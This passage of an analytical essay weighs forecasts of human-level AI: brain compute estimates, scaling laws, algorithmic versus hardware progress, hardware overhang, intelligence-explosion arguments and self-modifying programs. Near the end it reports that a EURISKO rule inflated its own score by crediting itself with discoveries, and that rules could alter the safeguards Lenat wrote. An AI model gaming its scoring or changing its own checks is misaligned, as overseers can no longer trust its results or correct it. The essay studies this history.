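Sandberg's account of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), allows thirty years for the software instead of twenty. Critics have mostly attacked the second premise, but the first is also more complicated than it looks.

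### How much computing a brain does

In 1998 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do similar work. He reckoned a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and movement as well as the retina does. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's nerve tissue, so he multiplied a billion by 75,000 and got roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

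The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed this and other methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of them is based on the number of signals passing between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and unlikely that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

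An Nvidia H100 reaches Carlsmith's central figure and sells for roughly $30,000, so by that estimate the first premise is already true. By his highest figure, the premise is still far from true, because reaching that figure would take a million H100s, which would cost about $30 billion. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the price of that much computing will fall to $30,000 in about 34 years.

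A program the size of a brain would also need about 100 terabytes of memory, at one byte for each of 10¹⁴ connections. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the program would fill about 1,250 of them even if one could do all the arithmetic. The chips would cost nearly $40 million, which is inexpensive for a large company but not for most laboratories.

All these figures assume a program that uses its hardware about as efficiently as the brain does, and nobody has such a program. An inefficient one might need thousands of times as much compute, while a very efficient one might need less than the brain. Programmers have made a matrix multiplication run more than 50,000 times faster on the same machine by improving the software. A forecaster therefore cannot say how much hardware is enough without assuming how efficient the software will be.

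### Whether software follows cheap hardware

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, disputed the second premise in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He argued that hardware improves exponentially but software does not, and that if anything, programs get slower and more bloated as machines get faster. Large programs also become brittle, so a small change in one place breaks something elsewhere. If people are this bad at writing large programs, better hardware will mostly allow them to write worse programs.

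In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He said that being able to imagine a future, such as one with jet-pack commuting, doesn't make it likely. Lanier's objection is about programmers' habits, so better programmers or better tools might answer it, but Pinker's objection would remain even if every programmer were excellent, because they would still have to know what to write.

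Sandberg wrote that since 1970 hardware had become a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. In chess, text processing and computer vision, he and Shulman found a real but often weak link between better hardware and better results. His explanation was that the necessary inventions are rare and have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten.

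Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, drew a different lesson from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. Each time, general methods that could use more compute overtook these programs. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human strategy, and the same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton singled out search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as compute grows.

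If he is right, Lanier and Pinker were worried about the wrong kind of program. People would only have to write a short program, which could learn the rest from examples on fast hardware. That would also explain Sandberg's disappointing record, since a billionfold increase in hardware does little for a program that cannot use it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had merely moved their ingenuity elsewhere. The networks that recognise objects in photographs, for instance, work well partly because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's examples are also limited as evidence because the programs all had a score to improve, such as whether a chess program won or a transcript was right. His lesson applies to general intelligence only if researchers can find a score for that too.

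### Scaling laws

Language models provided a score, their error in predicting text, and researchers found that it falls with compute in a regular way. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used formulas in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected them in 2022 with a formula that people call the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it:

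*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

*L* is the model's error, *N* is its number of weights, and *D* is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58, of which 0.89 is avoidable. With ten times the weights and ten times the text, training takes 100 times the compute and the avoidable error halves to 0.44. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase in compute.

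This is much better support for the second premise than Moravec or Solomonoff had. Before buying more hardware, a company can estimate how much its model's error will fall without any further invention. But the estimate doesn't directly measure abilities, and the company can't tell from an error of 2.13 instead of 2.58 whether the model can find a mistake in a set of accounts. The curve also applies to only one method of training. Kaplan and Hoffmann recommended different ways of dividing the same compute between a larger model and more text, and that difference alone had a large effect on the results.

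### Effective compute

A laboratory can lower a model's error by using more compute or a better method. Researchers combine both in one measure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it with a graph of ability against training compute, on which a better method shifts the whole line to the left.

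Suppose methods improve enough each year that the same result takes a third of the compute. After two years, it takes a ninth. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would then produce as good a model as a run of 9 × 10²⁶ operations using the methods of 2023.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, training compute for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency between twofold and sixfold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The algorithms' share is therefore log 3 / log 15, or about 41 per cent. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold and the algorithms' share rises to about 53 per cent.

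Not all of the rest comes from better computers. A laboratory can get five times the compute by waiting for chips that are five times better or by buying five times as many, and only the better chips are an improvement of the computer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year and the growth in spending on hardware at about 2.5 times. Using 1.5 for better chips, and attributing what is left of the factor of 5 to buying more of them and running them longer, gives these shares:

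| Algorithmic gain a year | Growth in effective compute | Better chips (%) | More chips, longer runs (%) | Algorithms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 18 | 52 | 30 |
| 3 times | 15 times | 15 | 44 | 41 |
| 6 times | 30 times | 12 | 35 | 53 |

Better chips contribute least in every row. Their share would be even smaller using the estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that hardware price-performance grows only about 1.3 times a year. The division slightly understates the contribution of computer engineers, because 100,000 chips are useful for one training run only if somebody has worked out how to connect them and keep them all busy. But most of the growth in physical compute has come from spending, which has limits that engineering does not. The two factors in *From AGI to ASI* multiply to growth of 3.75 times a year, and *The Economics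 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3 times a year. The largest training runs have been growing faster than either rate, but that can't continue indefinitely because no run can use more chips than exist.

### How fast algorithms have improved

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), the AI researcher Katja Grace looked at fields such as chess, factoring large numbers and scheduling. She found that better algorithms had produced gains roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware. The problems in those fields are fixed, so her comparison is mostly about optimisation.

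The usual starting point for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually round this to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. An earlier study of image recognition found almost the same rate, a halving every 9 months.

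Later estimates range from less than 2 times a year to 60.

| Source | What it covers | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, the most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, with post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | 3 to 4 | not given |
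| Epoch AI | A personal best guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything developers do to it afterwards. The first range is a confidence interval that Epoch recalculated with newer data, while MIRI's range comes from a forecast of about 20 times for the following year.

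*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, it uses families of Llama models, which Meta trained by the same recipe in different sizes. On average, multiplying the compute by *e* (about 2.7) raised ability by 0.168 units. Among the most capable models, ability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. A year of better methods therefore raised ability as much as multiplying compute by *e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

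The first of these numbers is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it. The estimated gain is fourfold a year using only the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1, because when compute appears to help less, more of the observed progress is attributed to methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different and were suspicious of it, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out.

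*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead takes levels of ability that models have already reached and tracks the least compute anyone has since used to match each one. That amount falls 16-fold a year at the median level and 60-fold on a weighted average. Matching an existing model is easier than making a better one, partly because developers can use the old model to teach the new one, a technique known as distillation. In one early case that Epoch describes, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

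Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found the same contrast in one set of 809 models. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods that spread through the industry made training about 7.5 times more efficient. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by a factor of 50. By contrast, the compute used for the best models grew almost 5,000 times, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute.

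That last figure may be too high. The comparison is between Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights, on two trillion tokens took about 8 × 10²³ operations, and 5,000 times that is 4 × 10²⁷. OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-4.5, but Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of the same year, is only an eighth of that total. If GPT-4.5 took less compute than Mertens and colleagues assumed, methods must have contributed more.

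Another reason for the spread is that "algorithmic" gains include better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with methods published in successive years from 2019 to 2025, each on collections of text from different years. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the newest methods as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The 2019 text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked, while the 2025 text came from pages across the whole web that a program had filtered for usefulness. Multiplying the two factors gives 44, but Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over the six years. They do not explain the gap, although they found the two kinds of gain to be mostly independent of each other.

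*Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post presenting an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for whatever improvement remains after accounting for compute. A laboratory that gets a better model by choosing its text more carefully has improved its method in one sense, but it has not discovered anything about how to build a mind. Patel and Han also point out that the text collections mostly draw on the same web pages, and repeatedly filtering the same text must eventually stop producing better models.

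The remaining differences come from statistics and from what people choose to count. Compute and methods improved during the same years, so their effects are hard to separate, and laboratories with better methods may also use more compute. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that such a bias could make the 2024 estimate as much as nine times too high. Most studies also miss much of post-training, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that some estimates agree on about 3 or 4 times a year but measure different things, since one describes the cost of running models and the others describe the cost of training them.

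None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether algorithms contribute 30 or 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute, but they make it very unlikely that the contribution is small for the models people actually use.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The 2024 study implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions produced these gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, from an older kind of network to a modern one, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7.

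They then included rough figures from other studies for three changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for models that use only some of their weights for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain was a factor of about 76, roughly 1/290 of the gain they were trying to explain.

They argue that most of the missing factor comes from two changes that help small models little and large models a lot. The larger is the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. A transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, can use every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds in a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers. Avoidable error fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.093) for the transformers and *C*^(−0.067)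 for the LSTMs, where *C* is the compute.

The small difference between the exponents matters more as compute grows. A transformer can keep the same error as an LSTM if its compute grows only as the 0.067 ÷ 0.093 = 0.72 power of the LSTM's. When the LSTM gets 1,000 times more compute, the transformer needs only about 145 times more, so its advantage becomes about seven times as large. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute people used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

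The second change is the correction of Kaplan's formulas. Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, whereas Hoffmann recommended increasing model size and training text about equally. By the equations in the paper, following Kaplan wastes almost no compute at 10²⁰ operations. It wastes a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², the size the paper takes as typical of 2023, and would waste a factor of around 100 at 10²⁶.

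In the reconstruction for 2023, switching to a transformer trained on Kaplan's advice contributes a factor of 352, Hoffmann's correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6. These multiply to about 3,360, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithms. The original figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over a decade may have been a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law over the same period.

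Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight GPUs over three days. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures come from extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents is a quarter larger or smaller than they measured, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also had years to find good settings for large transformers, but little reason to do the same for large LSTMs. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. It agrees with Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, in which a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and confirm.

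Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the effect may be even stronger than Gundlach and colleagues found. They assumed a constant 2x gain for models that use only some of their weights at a time, but two other studies found that this gain grows with compute, and put it at 7x and 20x for larger amounts. But some gains shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small models, but not filtering worked best with enough compute. Patel and Han suspect that the gain they found also shrinks with scale, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text.

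Scale dependence can't fully explain recent progress either. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the preceding year although training compute grew little, and better data explains that improvement more easily.

### Two sources that are not independent

The calculation that attributed 41 per cent of the growth to algorithms assumes that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. If that factor depends on scale, there may be no single answer to how much each source contributed.

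Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by 10 at the size of today's models and by 1,000 in models with a million times more compute. A laboratory that adopts the method first gains a factor of 10 from it, then a factor of 10⁸ when it buys a million times more hardware. A laboratory that buys the hardware first gains a factor of 10⁶ from it, then a factor of 1,000 from the method. Both end up with 10⁹ times their original effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the first laboratory would attribute 11 per cent of its progress to the method and the second 33 per cent, and both would be correct.

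Gundlach and colleagues found a related problem, which is that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers, all built in the same way, would appear to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage keeps growing with size, but would show no gain when compared with an ordinary transformer. A steady rate of algorithmic progress may therefore partly reflect people buying more hardware for an idea they already had. Working from an earlier version of the paper with larger totals, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if everyone had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

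Computing power also affects which algorithms researchers discover. At small sizes, a careful version of an old method can beat a rough version of a better one, so researchers may reasonably drop the better one. With enough compute, the difference becomes obvious. Forethought gives the example of a world in which nobody had found the transformer by 2026. Even a badly made transformer would then beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, and somebody would notice. In the other direction, Patel and Han argue that new methods were valuable mainly because they made more compute usable, rather than because they saved it, since very large training runs used to break down or run out of memory.

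So improving computers and designing better minds are hard to compare as separate efforts. Better hardware makes some design ideas more valuable and easier to recognise, and much of the hardware would be wasted without those ideas. This weakens Pinker's objection, since processing power did help researchers find out what programs to write. It also weakens the hope that clever researchers could reach human-level intelligence with the computers they already have. This matters for automated research, which would need computing power to test its ideas.

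### Ideas that suit the hardware

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the essential methods for training them by the 1980s, but processors then carried out one instruction after another, and neural networks need many multiplications at once. GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games, can do this. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in video frames. A year later another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

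The transformer also fits her account. An LSTM has to finish one token before it can begin the next, which leaves most of a GPU idle, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Gundlach and colleagues count operations rather than hours, so their figures leave out this speed advantage. It probably made researchers more willing to build large transformers.

Hooker's argument complicates Sutton's lesson. The methods that succeeded as compute grew were the best of those that ran well on the hardware available, and a better method may have failed because no chip suited it. This risk increases as chips become more specialised. A company that designs processors around the transformer makes transformers cheaper to run and alternatives relatively more expensive, even for researchers with good reasons to try them. Improving computers for today's AI could therefore delay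 the discovery of a better design.

### A discovery that comes late

Shulman and Sandberg drew a further conclusion from the argument about hardware that doesn't depend on whether the argument's second premise is true. They asked how much computing power will already be available when somebody first builds a human-level AI.

If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will succeed as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. The first program will use nearly all of that machine, and running more copies will require more hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers are stuck, creating a hardware overhang, which means that more computing power has already been built than the new program needs. Suppose one copy needs a billion dollars' worth of hardware today. If the program arrives 17 years from now, after ten doublings of performance per dollar, a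 billion dollars will run about a thousand copies on the first day, or one copy about a thousand times faster if the work can be divided. Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect a late and very sharp change, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late and smooth one.

Events since 2020 have supported some of their assumptions. Processing power has become as cheap as the first premise requires, at least by the middle estimates of how much computation a brain performs. The most capable models have also come from projects that spent close to what their owners could afford, as one would expect if hardware were the obstacle. The second premise allows two decades for the software, and that period has barely begun.

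The error of language models has fallen along smooth curves as compute grew, which counts against Sandberg's expectation that software would progress slowly and irregularly through rare inventions. His view still looks partly right, though. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that smooth progress depended on very few inventions, and the curves became smooth only after those inventions were made.

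Events have also undermined the assumption that a hardware-limited AI would leave little computing power for extra copies. Training a model takes vastly more compute than running it. A model that uses half a trillion weights at a time needs about 10¹² operations per token, so the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. A person writing four words a second without stopping would take about four million years to write that many words. The chips that train a model can therefore run a very large number of copies as soon as training ends, even if the software was not delayed. The number of copies is smaller for models that reason at length before they answer, and much smaller if human-level work needs as much reasoning as GPT-6 Astra used on its puzzle games.

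Discovering an algorithm late has a larger effect if its benefit grows with compute. Forethought suggests that a method that gives a 3-fold improvement now might give a 100-fold improvement if it were found after years of further growth in compute. But growing compute also makes such methods easier to notice, so a long delay becomes less likely as the possible overhang gets larger. The exceptions are ideas that today's chips run badly or that don't show up in the scores researchers use. If the discovery LeCun thinks is missing runs badly on today's chips, its finders may have to wait for new ones to use it at scale, and much of the hardware already built will be of little help.

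## A machine that speeds itself up and a machine that designs a better mind

People have done nearly all the work of improving computers and AI models. A machine that took over this work could also improve itself, and might then do the work better. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements. How far it would go depends on which abilities improve, since a machine can get faster at what it does without getting better at designing minds.

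### Good's argument

The best-known argument that it would go very far comes from I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking codes during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasoned as follows:

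1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition.

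A machine that designs better than people can doesn't necessarily design anything better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by pointing out that if people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines that people can design. If it can design something better than the best of those, it can therefore design something better than itself. But this doesn't show how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to build, and ever smaller improvements can continue forever and still add up to little.

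Good did not think the first machine would be easy to build. He wrote that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. With present training methods, a machine could conceivably surpass people without either people or the machine having that understanding. It would then have to improve on itself by the same sort of trial and error that produced it.

### Chalmers's premises

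Chalmers divides the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Soon" means within decades. As in his argument from evolution, he makes an exception in each premise for disasters, bans and similar obstacles.

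He supports the second premise by arguing that an extendible method will probably produce human-level AI, either directly or through another method. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method so that every child is a genius. A learning program looks more promising, since its makers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

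The scaling laws show that people can extend present training methods, though perhaps not easily, because each halving of a language model's avoidable error takes about a hundred times the compute. It is also unclear how far a model can surpass people by predicting what they write. Training by trial and error avoids this limit only where answers can be checked.

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose human intelligence is 1 and people can create a machine with intelligence 1.1. By the thesis, that machine can create one with intelligence of at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the *n*th generation can reach at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 by the 49th generation. If the gains instead fall from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on,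 intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the human level.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this possibility as an objection. Chalmers answered that his argument requires every generation to gain at least a fixed amount, so the gains can't shrink towards zero. The reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether anyone could build such a series of machines. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers acknowledges that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and says he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

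His evidence for the thesis is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers. If so, the example is evidence about the effects of design talent, but little evidence about the effects of intelligence.

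A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's argument. Suppose people train a superteacher, who surpasses all existing teachers at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Few people would expect one, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and because the pupils' brains set a limit. An AI designer can change the "brain" as well as the lessons, so the cases differ. But the two arguments have the same form, so the form alone can't establish that there would be an intelligence explosion.

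Chalmers adds that an explosion doesn't have to begin with general intelligence. Programming ability might amplify itself if programmers could write programs that were better at programming than they were. It would then matter how closely programming ability was connected with other abilities, because such programs might become extraordinarily good at writing software and still be unable to diagnose a simple mechanical fault.

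### The speed explosion

A speed explosion is a runaway increase in how fast machines think, with no change in what they can think. Solomonoff described one in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work that researchers put in. Once machines that match human researchers do this work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, their speed would pass any finite limit within four years.

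Chalmers combines the two explosions by supposing that each new machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, just under four years from the start, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent. He accepts that physical limits would stop the process well before it reached infinity.

Chip making would slow this process much earlier. Suppose each doubling also needs a new factory that takes a year to build, however fast its designers think. Ten doublings then take about 14 years instead of four, and after the first few they come roughly once a year. Thorstad, drawing on the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, argues more generally that the steps that can't go faster limit the whole process, just as they limit the benefit of adding cores to a processor.

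In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagined a virtual world inhabited by intelligent programs and considered different uses for extra compute.

| Use of the extra compute | For the inhabitants | For people watching from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the whole virtual world | No change, except that the outside world seems to slow down | Events become too fast to follow |
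| Speeding up only the inhabitants | More thought about each observation, but less information for each hour of thinking | Better-considered decisions |
| Speeding up only their surroundings | More information for each decision, but less time to think about it | Better-informed decisions |
| Adding more inhabitants | No individual becomes more intelligent | A larger society, which may or may not act more intelligently |

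What outsiders see also depends on where the compute comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, computers become ever more efficient while using a fixed amount of matter. For a while, outsiders could record what happened and play it back slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. Insiders would also have reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take up more and more matter, and outsiders soon have to compete with them for resources. Hutter concludes that outsiders would see intelligence increase only up to a certain point, and that insiders might see no increase.

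Chalmers thinks both groups would probably notice more than that. The inhabitants could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up, and new algorithms would change the quality of their thinking as well as its speed. He also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between speed and quality. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Most people would call such a being more intelligent, even if it only thought faster. But the example has the same problem as the factories, because much of the Manhattan Project's time went into producing uranium and plutonium, which fast thinking alone would not have done in a second.

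Speed can't replace every other ability. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. A dog that thought a million times faster would still not prove a theorem. He also asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that always gives the same answers but takes longer. A compiler is a good example for examining that question.

### A compiler run on its own source code

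A compiler can translate other programs and its own source code, S. An old compiler that does no optimisation translates S into a first working copy, A, which is slow. A then translates S into a second copy, B. Because A optimises whatever it translates, B runs faster than A. Suppose B is four times as fast, so a job that takes A 40 minutes takes B ten.

B can now translate S as well, producing a third copy, C, which is identical to B and therefore no faster. A and B both follow the instructions in S, so they translate the same text in the same way, and B is just faster. Every later copy is also identical to B. The maintainers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this to check for faults. Their standard procedure compiles the compiler three times and compares the last two copies, which should be identical.

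The compiler has improved the program that makes improvements, which resembles recursive self-improvement, but it stops after one round because the compiler runs faster using the same method. To improve it further, someone has to think of a new way to optimise programs and then write a better S.

A program can sometimes use extra speed to produce a better result. Imagine a compiler that always works for exactly an hour and tries as many alternative translations as it can. Suppose the first round makes it 4 times as fast, and each doubling of the number of alternatives adds another 0.2 to that figure. In the second round it can try four times as many alternatives, so it reaches 4.4 times its original speed. The third round brings it to 4.43, and later gains are negligible. The recursion is now genuine, but it dies out because each gain in speed allows only a much smaller one. A search with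 better returns would go further, so this example shows only that recursion by itself doesn't guarantee an explosion.

### Programs that change their own methods

Researchers have also designed programs that can change how they work. American computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed EURISKO at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s. German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, in 2003. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025.

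| Program | What it may alter | How it accepts a change | What people measured | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its concepts and rules of thumb | Scores for usefulness, with Lenat's guidance | Victories in a war game in 1981 and 1982 | It found few valuable new rules without his help |
| Gödel machine | All of its software | A proof that the change is worth making | No full working version to measure | Useful changes are very hard to prove useful |
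| Darwin Gödel Machine | The program around a fixed language model | A check that it still works, then scores on programming tests | A rise from 20 to 50 per cent on one test | After 80 rounds, with the model unchanged |

EURISKO stored its rules of thumb in the same form as its other concepts, so it could apply the rules to each other. A rule might recommend looking at extreme cases, or making a rule more specific if it rarely worked. Lenat used the program to design fleets for Traveller, a game in which players spend an imaginary budget on warships. Its unusual fleets won the national tournament twice. Lenat went through the program's results each morning and removed bad ideas, and he credited the first victory about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program.

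One new rule soon got nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Since rules could also alter any safeguard he wrote, he eventually put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't change it. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown explained that an earlier program of his had worked well partly because small changes to short mathematical programs often produce something meaningful, which small changes to rules of thumb seldom do. Lenat concluded that programs needed far more knowledge of the world, and spent most of his remaining career supplying it by hand in a project called Cyc. Other researchers had no copy of EURISKO to test at the time, so the accounts of what it did come mostly from him.

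A Gödel machine would have a much stricter test for accepting changes. It starts with a description of its hardware, its own program, its surroundings and its goal, written as axioms, and searches for proofs from them. It rewrites itself only when it has proved that doing so immediately would serve its goal better than continuing to search. Because continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite, the machine can't accept a small gain when it could prove that waiting is better. It may also rewrite the part that searches for proofs.

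This works for a change like the compiler's, where one can prove that the new program gives the same answers sooner. It is far less clear how a machine could prove that a new way of learning will do better in an ordinary office, because nobody has complete axioms for an office. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would also miss some good changes. Chalmers says he is "given pause" by how far implementation lags behind the theory.

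Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their program is an agent that uses a language model to edit code, including its own. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, shows it a record of its failures, and has it write a modified version of itself. If the new version can still edit code, the system tests it on programming problems and adds it to the archive. Agents with mediocre scores stay in the archive because they sometimes lead to better ones. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on another test. The changes the agents made to themselves included better editing tools and a way to produce several solutions and choose between them.

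Versions of the experiment without self-modification or without the archive did worse, so the recursion helped. But the language model's weights, the tests and the rules for choosing parents never changed. An agent with better tools got more out of the same model, much as GPT-6 Astra did better at puzzle games with a different harness.

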